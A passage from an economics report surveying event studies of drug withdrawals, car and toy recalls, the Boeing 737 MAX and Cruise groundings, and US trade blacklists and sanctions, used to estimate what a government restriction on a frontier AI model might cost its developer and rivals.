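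The best-known drug withdrawal was voluntary and cost the company heavily. On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a three-year trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's share price fell by nearly 27% and it lost about $25 billion of market value, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004). Researchers had raised doubts about the drug's safety for years, but Merck denied the link until the day before the withdrawal. Its chief executive said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, according to KFF Health News's *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

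Lost sales cannot explain the size of the one-day fall in Merck's market value. Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, 11% of Merck's total, so the fall equaled ten years of the drug's sales. Merck put the cost of returned and unsold pills at $491.6 million and the administrative cost of the withdrawal at $141.4 million.

Lawsuits probably explain much of the rest. Zhang reports that one Wall Street analyst estimated Merck's legal costs at up to $12 billion in November 2004 and up to $38 billion a month later. The higher estimate exceeds the whole fall in market value, so it is unclear how much of the fall was reputational loss. Investors were still revising their estimates in August 2005, when Merck's shares fell another 7.7% after a Texas jury awarded one Vioxx user's widow $253.4 million.

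Merck also risked losing the FDA's confidence. Between 1995 and 2001, the FDA approved 13 major Merck drugs in an average of under 11 months, while Pfizer's applications took more than 24 months. The bank Merrill Lynch estimated that the faster approvals brought Merck $3.3 billion in extra sales. After Vioxx, analysts expected the FDA to demand a long-term safety study before it approved Arcoxia, a similar Merck drug.

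### When the whole industry loses value

An action against one drug can also lead investors to expect stricter rules for every maker. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) examined drugs that companies recalled just before the US Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962. Announcements of dangerous side effects lowered the share prices of the drugs' makers and of the industry as a whole.

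Dranove and Olsen tested several explanations for the wider fall. Sales of other drugs did not drop, which suggests that the announcements had not made patients and doctors distrust medicines in general. European drug makers that did little business in the United States did not lose value, which suggests that investors had not come to see drugs everywhere as riskier. Both results fit the explanation that investors expected US regulation, which would raise costs for companies that sold in the United States whether or not their own drugs were dangerous.

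In the recalls of the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, only the makers of the recalled drugs lost value. Congress had already introduced the stricter testing requirements, so investors learned little about future rules from another dangerous drug. Consistent with this, in an earlier draft, Krieger, Li and Thakor (2018) reported no sign that the FDA became stricter with other drugs for the same disease after an advisory.

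*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) reports that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its value, or $2.31 billion, after Tylenol capsules were poisoned in 1982. Strict packaging rules for all over-the-counter drugs followed. Other drug firms also lost significant value, but not around the time of the incident, so a study that looked for spillovers only in the days after the poisonings would have missed these losses.

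### What rivals gain

Rival drugs usually gain patients when a competitor leaves the market. In September 1997, the makers of Pondimin and Redux, two weight-loss drugs prescribed as part of the popular fen-phen combination, withdrew them because of potentially fatal side effects. Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, examined the weight-loss drugs that stayed on sale. More existing patients stopped taking these drugs, presumably because the news made the whole class look dangerous. But new use more than made up for this loss, so total use of the remaining drugs rose.

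Zhang found that competitors' sales rose after the withdrawals of Rezulin, a diabetes drug, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug, although the competitors' marketing became less effective. The makers of Rezulin and Baycol also lost sales on their other products.

Rivals' gains from label changes are less certain. Higgins and colleagues interpret the smaller percentage falls in the wider markets as evidence that many patients switched. However, those markets have larger total sales, so the same loss would be a smaller percentage even if nobody switched. If a relabelled drug had 30% of its immediate market, a 16.9% fall in its sales would cut the market's sales by 5.1% without any switching. If its share was smaller, rivals must have lost sales too. The evidence for switching is better in markets with only one relabelling in the period, where the drug's sales fell by 10.8% and total sales did not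 fall significantly. In markets with several relabellings, total sales fell by 5 to 6%, which suggests that repeated warnings drive some patients away from treatment altogether.

Gains in sales do not always raise a rival's share price. Hingorani and colleagues found that competitors' shares fell when the FDA announced a recall. In the Vioxx case, Pfizer's shares rose by 1.4% on the day, and the company immediately began a campaign to attract Vioxx users to its painkiller, Celebrex. But both drugs were COX-2 inhibitors, and Dawn's *Arthritis drug withdrawn* (2004) quoted a pharmacologist who saw implications for every drug in that class. In April 2005, Pfizer agreed to the FDA's request to withdraw Bextra, another COX-2 inhibitor, which had sold $1.05 billion in 2004. A rival with a very similar product may therefore gain customers at first but face the same restriction later.

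Companies still developing a competing drug seem to see more risk than opportunity in a safety advisory. Krieger and colleagues found that after an advisory, developers without an approved drug for the disease started fewer projects for it and shut down more. By contrast, Conti and colleagues found that when an advisory concerned a leading drug, established makers of its substitutes raised their promotional spending by 49% over three months.

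### Has a warning ever made a drug maker more valuable?

None of these studies found that a danger warning raised a maker's value by showing that its drug was potent. The closest case is AstraZeneca, whose shares rose around an advisory on its cholesterol drug Crestor in March 2005. Conti and colleagues found that the press had reported unrelated news about the company at the same time, which could explain the rise. Investors may also have been relieved that the advisory was not worse. Earlier medical studies had already linked Crestor to side effects, and the advisory mainly named groups of patients, such as those over 65, at higher risk of muscle damage.

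The makers' behaviour also counts against a potency effect. A company that thought a warning was good advertising would promote the drug more afterwards, but six months after an advisory, makers had cut spending on promotion to doctors by 46% and visits by sales representatives by 45%. AstraZeneca was an exception and increased its promotion of Crestor. Sales also fell most with boxed warnings, the strongest official statements about a drug's danger, and ordinary warnings.

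One reason is that investors already know how well a drug works. To win approval, a company must run trials that measure the drug's benefits, and it publishes the main results. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, an event study of 13,807 trials, found that share prices moved sharply on the day of the results. In one extreme case, the abnormal return after a trial met its main goal reached 485%. Hingorani and colleagues found that prices also rise when the FDA approves a drug. By the time the agency issues a safety warning, often years later, the share price already reflects the drug's benefits.

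A drug's harmful effect is also rarely the effect patients take it for. Vioxx's effect on the heart did not indicate how well it relieved pain. Even if a side effect did indicate a strong drug, the doctor who chooses the treatment is responsible for the patient's safety and usually has alternatives.

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits and considers what other treatments exist, which makes a potency effect even less likely. If two drugs have the same side effects, the FDA has more reason to keep the effective one on sale with a warning and to remove the mediocre one. If investors understand this, a withdrawal should slightly lower their opinion of how useful the drug was.

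Opioid painkillers come closest to a product that is dangerous for the same reason it is useful. Conti and colleagues studied nine drugs, including Duragesic, a skin patch that releases the opioid fentanyl. The FDA issued an advisory about deaths and overdoses, and six months later the maker's promotional spending on the patch was significantly lower. The warning could in theory have advertised the drug's strength, but doctors already knew how strong fentanyl was. Conti and colleagues do not report the maker's share price separately, so this case cannot show how investors reacted to the warning.

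### How far the comparison carries to AI

The drug evidence is most useful for estimating costs. It shows that a company's market value may fall by several times the sales it loses, that customers move to rivals when a product disappears, and that the first serious actions in an industry can lower every firm's value. The rules for frontier AI models are still changing, as drug rules were in 1962, so investors can probably learn something from an order against one developer about the costs its rivals will face.

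Some costs are likely to differ in size between drug makers and AI developers. Much of Merck's loss came from expected lawsuits by patients whom Vioxx had harmed. A dangerous AI model is more likely to harm third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who may have more trouble proving which model the attacker used. Armour and colleagues' study of British penalties suggests that customers care less about harm to outsiders. A developer can also retrain a model or add safeguards, while a drug maker cannot remove a side effect without inventing a new drug. But the average relabelled drug had more than five years of patent protection left, and a frontier model may lead its field for only a few months, so a suspension of a few weeks would take up a larger part of the model's best earning period.

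Drug safety actions are least comparable to AI interventions that reveal what a model can do, because the dangerous ability may also be the useful one. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to repair them and criminals who want to exploit them. If a government restricts the model because it is too good at finding flaws, it also confirms an ability that customers pay for. The drug record has only a few similar cases, such as Duragesic, and in those the drug's strength was already common knowledge.

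Investors may already have learned from public tests much of what a restriction on an AI model could reveal. But the FDA confirms that a drug works before it goes on sale, and no agency does the same for AI models, so investors have more left to learn about them.

The financial effect of a restriction also depends on the reason for it. A model with weak safeguards resembles a drug with a bad side effect, because customers aren't paying for the defect, so the drug studies suggest that restricting it would cause the developer a loss. A government that restricted models for their abilities alone would act against the strongest ones first, whereas the FDA has reason to be most lenient with the drugs that work best. Investors could then reasonably treat a restriction as good news about the model, which they have no such reason to do with a drug withdrawal. The June 2026 order combined both cases,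 because its official reason was a jailbreak, a failure of safeguards, but some customers wanted the ability behind those safeguards.

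## Evidence from recalls and groundings

The maker of a faulty car, toy or aircraft can usually repair it and resume sales, and an AI developer can often do the same with a model. Recalls and groundings may therefore be a better guide than drug withdrawals to what a halt costs when the danger can be fixed.

### The dispute over car recalls

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) asked whether stock market losses alone are enough to deter companies from making faulty products. Their main sample was 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. For each recall, they added up the company's abnormal stock returns from five trading days before the *Wall Street Journal* reported it to five days after.

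The recalling company lost 1.60% of its value on average, with a t-value of 3.4. That came to about $141 million per recall in 1981 prices, or roughly $200 per car. GM spent only about $35 per car on recalls in 1982. Lost sales could not explain the difference, because earlier research found that sales of a recalled model line fell by about 5% for a single month.

The two competitors lost value too, by an average of 1.01%. Between 1975 and 1981 they lost 2.40%, almost as much as the recalling company, which lost 2.48%. In those years GM lost more when Ford or Chrysler announced a recall (2.92%) than when it announced one itself (1.28%). Jarrell and Peltzman checked whether the car industry was simply doing badly, and found that the average abnormal return in periods without recalls was only about −0.5%.

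Larger recalls did not cost shareholders detectably more, even though recalls in the sample ranged from 14,000 cars to 12 million. This fits poorly with the idea that shareholders' losses measured the cost of the recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman blamed poor data, since repairs cost from $10 to $1,000 per car.

They also studied 32 announcements about drugs and medical devices. The makers lost 6.13% of their value on average, about twelve times the estimated direct cost of 0.53%. But that estimate covered little more than the destroyed stock, and Gerard Butters, an economist at the commission, pointed out that it left out lost sales and compensation for injuries. Other drug companies lost just over 1% each time, and Butters calculated that 32 such losses, if permanent, would have cost their investors more than 27% of their money.

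Jarrell and Peltzman had data on lawsuits for only one case, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to the deaths of some users. Its maker, A. H. Robins, lost about $150 million of market value around two announcements in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that the lawsuits would cost about $38 million in 1974 terms, and concluded that the loss in market value was several times too large to be explained by them. Robins went bankrupt in 1985 because of those lawsuits, and a court later set the compensation at about $2.5 billion. Even after discounting at the 10% a year that Jarrell and Peltzman used, that is more than $500 million in 1974 terms, so the loss in market value had been too small. A fall in value that looks like reputational loss can therefore reflect investors' expectations of direct costs that the company has not yet paid.

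Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They kept the event-study method but removed recalls that overlapped with each other or with other news about the company. Among the remaining recalls, they found little significant loss for the recalling companies or their competitors.

Other news was a serious problem. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, studied 119 car recalls and found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published another story about the same company on 56% of the announcement days. But removing half or more of the events also makes the average much less precise, so the smaller sample may explain part of the change from a significant result to an insignificant one.

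Marcus and Bromiley's daily figures suggest that the length of the event window also mattered. They found a loss of 0.72% over the day of the announcement and the day before, then a rebound about a week later. Adding up their abnormal returns from five days before the announcement gives these totals:

| Last day counted | Cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 5 days after (Jarrell and Peltzman's window) | −1.1% |
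| 6 days after | −0.5% |
| 8 days after | −0.1% |
| 10 days after | −0.6% |

The two samples roughly agree over Jarrell and Peltzman's eleven-day window. They differ on what happened afterward, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marcus and Bromiley suggest that investors may have overreacted and then corrected themselves, but concede that the rebound could be chance. *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (1986) reports the opposite pattern, with prices still reacting about two months after the news.

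The effect also varied widely between companies and periods. A second study, *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989), covered only the 91 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed in the previous year. The clearest losses were in 1977–78, when the US road safety regulator was forcing recalls most vigorously, and at Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy. About 40% of the recalls had a positive abnormal return. The evidence suggests that a typical car recall cost its maker around 1% of its value within a week, that the loss may not have lasted, and that weak companies under a strict regulator lost more.

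Even the direct cost of a recall is hard to estimate. For Ford's 1978 recall of 1.5 million Pintos, whose fuel tanks could catch fire in a crash, Bromiley and Marcus estimated a direct cost of between $34 million and $151 million. Most of the difference comes from lost sales, which they put at $1 million or $98 million depending on the method. Subtracting the low estimate of direct cost from the fall in market value gives a much larger reputational loss than subtracting the high one.

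### Later and larger samples

*Product Reliability and Firm Value* (Barber and Darrough, 1996) extended the car evidence to 1973–92 and added Honda, Nissan and Toyota. It found that shareholders lost significantly when their company announced a recall. According to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*, the American companies recalled between 44% and 50% of cars sold, and the Japanese companies between 21% and 37%. Investors must expect many recalls at such rates, so the fall in share price on the day of an announcement understates what recalls cost a company over time.

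*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. The recalling firms lost 1.72% of their market value over eleven days, or about $286 million on average. That is close to the 1.87% that Bernon and colleagues found over three days. Suppliers that depended on the recalling firm lost 1.23%, and competitors lost a little. The recalling firms spent more on advertising, and their sales fell relative to those of similar companies. Firms that had invested more in their brands lost less.

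*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) uses recalls to estimate the value of a firm's reputation. In the model, buyers cannot see how carefully a firm works, so they treat each recall as a sign of carelessness and pay less until the firm has gone some time without another. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of the value of vehicle and other transport manufacturers. But the estimate relies on Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that drug recalls reduced firm value by twelve times their direct cost. Their figures for car recalls, a $200 loss in value against a $35 direct cost, give a multiple of about six, so the 8.3% is probably too high.

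Food Safety News' *Study five major factors impact economic costs of meat poultry recalls* (2015) reports that shareholders' losses from meat and poultry recalls depended most on the seriousness of the health risk. Large, diversified companies could absorb a serious recall, while a small company that relied on the recalled product might go bankrupt.

### Why early recalls can cost more

Regulators want companies to recall dangerous products before anyone is hurt. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) examined recalls of US consumer products between 1996 and 2007, and found that share prices fell more when companies acted early and on their own initiative than when they responded more passively. This was true across types of company and product.

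Chen and colleagues' explanation is that investors cannot see how bad a defect is, so they infer it from the company's behaviour. Suppose one defect in five is severe and costs the company 10% of its value, while the others cost 1%. Companies recall early in 60% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones. An early recall therefore means a 43% chance that the defect is severe and an expected loss of 4.9%. For a late recall, the chance is 11% and the expected loss is 2.0%. Investors who reason this way lower the share price more for a company that acts responsibly by recalling early, even if they have nothing against responsible behaviour.

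Timing may explain part of this finding. When a company delays a recall, injury reports can lower its share price for weeks before the announcement. A study of only the days around the announcement would omit that loss and understate the cost of waiting.

Hingorani and colleagues' drug study seems to show the opposite, since share prices fell when the regulator ordered a recall but not when the company recalled the drug voluntarily. However, regulators do not choose their cases at random. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, found that among car recalls from 1980 to 1998, the government tended to start the larger and less hazardous ones, often on older models and at financially weak companies. A simple comparison of ordered and voluntary recalls would mix the effect of the order with the effects of these differences.

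Chen and colleagues' result means that an AI developer could alarm investors more by pausing a model voluntarily than by waiting for an order. If investors inferred that the danger was severe, they might also take it as a sign of a powerful model, which could help the developer. The recalls in these samples offered no such possibility, because a hazard such as a toaster's fire risk is not a sign of a better product.

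### When the whole industry pays

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all of the toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) used monthly sales data on toys for infants and young children to study how parents reacted. Stores had already stopped selling 78% of the recalled toys and immediately removed the rest, so any fall in sales had to come from unrecalled toys.

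Sales at Christmas 2007 were about 30% lower for the types of toy that a manufacturer had recalled. Manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% less than in 2005, probably because parents distrusted them too, since most of the industry manufactured in China. Toy companies' share prices also fell across the industry, and Congress passed a stricter safety law in 2008.

The recalling manufacturers' other toys outsold those of manufacturers with no recalls. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large companies may have promoted their unaffected lines, or that parents did not know which company made which brand. Many parents would not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys, for example. An AI developer usually sells all its models under one well-known name, so it could not count on the same confusion.

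### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, with more than 4,000 unfilled orders, when one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings.

Boeing's shares fell 5.3% on Monday 11 March 2019, the first trading day after the second 737 MAX crash, when China grounded the aircraft. They fell another 6.1% on Tuesday, when European regulators did the same. Boeing lost about $27 billion in market value over the two days, while the wider market rose. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on Wednesday, and the shares rose 0.5%. An event study of the US order alone would find no loss, because investors had already seen the crash and the foreign bans.

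The grounding lasted 20 months, far longer than Boeing had forecast. In January 2020 the company stopped production and estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, about two-thirds of the initial fall in market value. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. At the end of 2019 the shares were 23% below their level before the crash, although the US market had risen by about 18%. The investors who sold in March had therefore underestimated the cost. Later prices are poor evidence of the grounding's effect because the pandemic stopped most air travel in early 2020.

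Airbus, Boeing's only large competitor, delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, against Boeing's 380. But it could not quickly take over Boeing's customers because it had already sold years of production of its competing jets. Boeing's suppliers also lacked alternatives. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage and earned about half its revenue from the MAX, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020.

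### Cruise's driverless taxis

The closest earlier case of a government halting an AI product on safety grounds involved Cruise, GM's driverless-taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about them. Two days later Cruise also took its driverless cars off the road in every other state.

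GM's shares fell by about 2% on the day of the suspension, but that figure is almost useless for measuring the suspension's effect. GM had withdrawn its profit forecast that morning because of a strike, and the union then extended the strike to one of GM's most profitable factories. Cruise was also a small, loss-making part of GM.

Cruise's own valuation is more informative. Investors had valued the company at more than $30 billion in 2021. After the suspension, Cruise cut the price it assigned to employees' shares from $24.27 to $11.80, a fall of 51%. The new price was an appraisal, not a market price, and it also reflected other events since October. The chief executive had resigned, Cruise had dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and GM had cut Cruise's budget. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition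 and the time and money needed to expand.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, kept its permits and continued to expand. In October 2024 it raised $5.6 billion at a valuation of more than $45 billion. If California's action made investors more wary of driverless cars in general, Waymo's progress and the loss of its main competitor outweighed that.

Investors learned from the suspension that Cruise's technology was less capable than they had thought, since a better driving system would have detected the woman under the car. Cruise's loss is therefore good evidence of what a halt costs a developer with little other revenue, but poor evidence of the financial effect when a government restricts a model for being too capable.

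### Fault, repair and reach

Shareholders can lose money at first even when the company is not at fault. The Tylenol capsules in the 1982 poisonings were contaminated after they left Johnson & Johnson's factory, but Jarrell and Peltzman measured a 16% loss to the company's shareholders in about two weeks. Fault seems to matter more for recovery. Tylenol, sold in packaging that was harder to tamper with, regained most of its lost customers within about a year. Boeing and Cruise had each lost the confidence of the regulator whose approval they needed to resume. The 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service, and Cruise's driverless taxis never returned.

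In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after battery failures, one of which caused a fire. Nobody had died, and only about 50 of the aircraft were in service. Boeing's shares fell 3.4% on the day of the grounding, but they were above their earlier level by the time the FAA approved a new battery design about three months later. The recovery suggests that investors will ignore a halt if they expect a quick fix, although Boeing had other good news that spring and the grounding may still have cost it money. Investors can also be badly wrong about how long a fix will take, as they were with the 737 MAX.

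Competitors gain when the fault belongs to one company and they have spare capacity, as Waymo did, but lose when customers or regulators see the fault as common to the industry, as with lead paint. AI developers usually have more room to take on customers than Airbus did, but their models also share many weaknesses. If a government halts one model over a danger that other models share, as Anthropic argued the June 2026 order did, investors have reason to mark down the competitors as well.

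## Evidence from trade blacklists and financial sanctions

Studies of drug warnings and recalls mostly found that the maker lost value, and none found that it gained value because its product was dangerous. Trade blacklists and financial sanctions could turn out differently because the government imposing them is usually a foreign one, so the firm's own government may compensate it. Some research finds that sanctioned firms gained relative to firms that were not sanctioned.

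### How blacklists and sanctions work

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the department usually refuses these licences. The licence requirement also applies to foreign sellers that use American components, software or manufacturing equipment.

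The US Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to stop exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction. It now adds organisations for any activity it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. It added the chipmaker Jinhua in October 2018, two days before US prosecutors charged it with stealing trade secrets from its US competitor Micron. It added the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019 for breaking US sanctions on Iran.

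An Entity List entry limits what a firm can buy, unlike a recall or suspension, which restricts its sales. A blacklisted phone maker can still sell phones, but it has to build them without American parts.

Targeted sanctions penalize named firms or people instead of a whole country. In the harshest kind, the US Treasury freezes a firm's assets under US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it. Foreigners who help the firm with significant transactions risk sanctions themselves (Fastmarkets, *Deripaska, Rusal sanctions bullish for US aluminium market; Glencore affected*). These sanctions can therefore cut off a firm's sales as well as its supplies. A milder kind only forbids Americans to invest in the firm.

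Unlike drug withdrawals and recalls, these measures also protect the country that imposes them, and rarely the firm's customers. Armour and colleagues found that British firms lost little value when their misconduct harmed outsiders, so a blacklisting may do little damage to a firm's reputation with its customers.

### What happened to blacklisted Chinese firms

An event study of the blacklisted firms' own shares would be the most direct test of whether investors treat a blacklisting as good news, but few of these firms have traded shares. Huawei, the best-known company on the Entity List, is private. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, identified 670 Chinese companies and research institutions on the list at the end of 2023. Only 60 were companies with shares on mainland Chinese exchanges, and the United States had added 46 of those while their shares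 were trading.

With the volatility assumed in the first section's worked example, 46 independent events would be enough to detect an average three-day effect of about 1.3%. But the Commerce Department often adds many firms on the same day, so these 46 events provide less evidence than 46 independent ones would. Liu et al. and Crosignani et al. both measured abnormal returns for the blacklisted firms' suppliers, not for the blacklisted firms.

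*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare blacklisted Chinese firms with others, including private companies. Blacklisting reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its total assets by 36% and its employment by 33%, and most of the effects persisted. The typical blacklisted firm survived, and blacklisting did not significantly change the solvency ratio, the share of a firm's assets funded by its owners' money.

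The fall in revenue may overstate the owners' loss, because Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether blacklisted firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions. If a firm moved half its contracts to a new company with the same owners, its revenue would halve even though the owners had lost nothing.

Liu and colleagues studied only companies with traded shares and found no significant change in their return on assets, the ratio of profit to assets. This is consistent with the larger losses that Albertson and colleagues found, because a firm's return stays at about 6% if its profit falls from 6 to 4 while its assets fall from 100 to 67. The traded companies also spent between 195 and 248 million yuan a year more on research and development, compared with average spending of 684 million yuan. They filed more patents, which may bring in income later, but the research was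 an extra cost at first.

### Losses for American suppliers, gains for Chinese ones

Crosignani and colleagues examined 156 US companies that sold to Chinese organisations on the Entity List or on two related Commerce Department lists. They studied 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022 and calculated abnormal returns from ten trading days before each announcement to twenty days after. The suppliers lost 2.5% of their value on average. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and prices did not recover within twenty days. In the ten days before the announcement, the average abnormal return was an insignificant −0.6%, so investors had apparently not expected the news.

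The 2.5% loss came to $857 million per supplier, which implies the average supplier was worth about $34 billion. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied this loss by 156 to reach a total of $130 billion. The total is less certain than the percentage. It is too high if the largest suppliers lost less than 2.5%, perhaps because a single Chinese customer mattered less to them.

Other event studies found similar losses. Allen (2021) found that US suppliers of blacklisted Chinese technology companies lost 2.2%. Liu and colleagues found a loss of 2.70% over eleven days, and a poster version of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* puts it at 2.93%. These studies cover many of the same events, so they do not independently confirm each other. The number of affected suppliers jumped in May 2019, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei. About a third of the suppliers in Liu and colleagues'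 sample made semiconductors, and the trade war was affecting that whole industry at the time. Crosignani and colleagues adjusted share prices for market movements and for company size and value, but not for industry, so some of the measured loss may be due to the trade war.

The suppliers' accounts show that at least part of the loss was real. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which the first blacklisting of a customer was not the one that lowered the supplier's share price most. This could exaggerate the effect, but they report similar, though less precise, results with those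 cases included.

The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that the United States had not blacklisted. Compared with similar exporters, they ended relationships with such customers 50% to 75% more often and started 60% to 68% fewer relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further restrictions, or feared that these customers would pass goods on to blacklisted firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for these losses with customers in the United States or allied countries.

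The blacklisted Chinese firms replaced lost suppliers more easily. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, because new Chinese suppliers replaced American ones. Some also bought more from other countries. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold them more chipmaking machines for several years before its government restricted the sales.

Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit when a customer was blacklisted. Liu and colleagues found that the suppliers' shares gained 3.48% in the eleven days around the blacklisting, and the gain remained statistically significant after a correction for events that happen together. But the paper is an early draft and has inconsistencies. Its abstract reports that Chinese suppliers filed more patents, while its results section describes a dampening effect on their innovation.

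### SenseTime's interrupted flotation

The US Commerce Department added SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, to its Entity List in 2019 over the company's alleged role in Xinjiang, according to the South China Morning Post. SenseTime opened orders for its Hong Kong IPO on 7 December 2021. Three days later, the US Treasury added it to a list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies", which barred Americans from investing in it (CGTN, 2021). SenseTime postponed the $768 million offering on 13 December (Lau, 2021).

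SenseTime restarted the offering a week later without American investors. Nine cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the sale opens to others, promised about $512 million. They included state-backed funds (Lung and Li, 2021). SenseTime sold the shares at HK$3.85, the lowest price in its range, and raised $740 million. On 30 December, the first day of trading, the shares rose by as much as 23% before closing at HK$4.13, up 7.3%, while the Hang Seng index of Hong Kong shares gained 0.11% (Murdoch and Wu, 2021).

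SenseTime set its IPO price after the news of the blacklisting, so the first-day rise measures only how cheaply it sold the shares, not whether the blacklisting made investors value the company more. The gain went to the investors who bought in the IPO, not to SenseTime. Business Recorder quoted an analyst who thought that investors had already accounted for the news and that the low price had left room for a rise.

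Comparing the two offerings gives a better estimate of the cost. The second had the same price range and fundraising goal as the first, according to The Bamboo Works' *SenseTime Shrugs Off U.S. Sanctions, Jumps in HK Debut*. SenseTime raised about 4% less than the $768 million it had sought and started trading 13 days late. An earlier rumour had put the target at HK$15.6 billion, or about $2 billion, but the company had settled on a much lower goal before the Treasury acted.

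Although the price differed only slightly, the mix of willing buyers changed. Murdoch and Wu reported poor demand from international investors, and cornerstone investors committed 69% of the money raised. Without them the offering might have failed. But Chinese state funds often invest in large domestic companies anyway, so their participation does not prove that the state was compensating SenseTime.

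### Zhipu's route to the stock market

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the AI developer now also known as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025 on the grounds that the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu was private, so it had no share price to show how investors reacted. In the first half of 2025 it lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million, according to Caixin Global (2026), so its survival depended on raising capital.

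In April 2025, Zhipu began preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. It switched to Hong Kong after the Chinese securities regulator did not respond to its plan, which suggests that being blacklisted does not guarantee a firm quick help from its own government.

Zhipu had raised $558 million by the time its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Small investors had bid for more than a thousand times the shares available to them (Zhou, *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*). The shares closed their first day 13.2% above the offer price (Cha, *China's AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*). Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, put the company's market value at about $7.4 billion.

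The Chinese chip designer Biren rose 76% on its first day of trading in Hong Kong, six days before Zhipu's debut. A strategist quoted in Fortune (2026) attributed the rise to Biren's scarcity value as the exchange's first stock focused on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Biren had been on the Entity List since 2023, so the blacklisting cannot explain why its shares rose so much more than Zhipu's.

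Zhipu then raised far more money, selling another $4 billion of shares in July 2026 (Linklaters, 2026). In September it planned to raise about $5 billion more (Li, 2026). The Entity List entry did not stop investors from funding Zhipu, but it probably did not attract them either, because most of the increase in the company's value came more than a year later.

One rise in Zhipu's share price may be linked to the blacklisting. The shares gained 37% on 21 July 2026 amid reports that the company had completed a large data centre using only Chinese chips (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). If investors had been worried about Zhipu's access to American chips, part of this gain was relief, and the blacklisting had been holding the share price down. But Zhipu's shares are so volatile that much of a single day's movement could be due to other news or to no news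 at all.

### Sanctioned firms in Russia

The United States and the European Union began sanctioning individual Russian firms and people in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, found that sanctioned firms lost significant revenue, assets and employees compared with similar unsanctioned firms. The losses were larger in industries that relied on Western services. Firms that the Russian government considered strategically important did better than other sanctioned firms. Ahn and Ludema explain this with a model in which the government shields important firms, at a cost that adds substantially to the total cost of the sanctions.

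By contrast, *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost* (Nigmatulina, 2022) found that the average sanctioned firm gained 35% more capital and 21% more revenue relative to other firms after the sanctions. The study used data on more than 600,000 Russian firms between 2014 and 2020. Data on subsidies, government contracts and loans showed that state protection explained the gains. The estimated capital gain is 38% in a later draft (Nigmatulina, 2023), and was 60% for state-owned firms in an earlier version.

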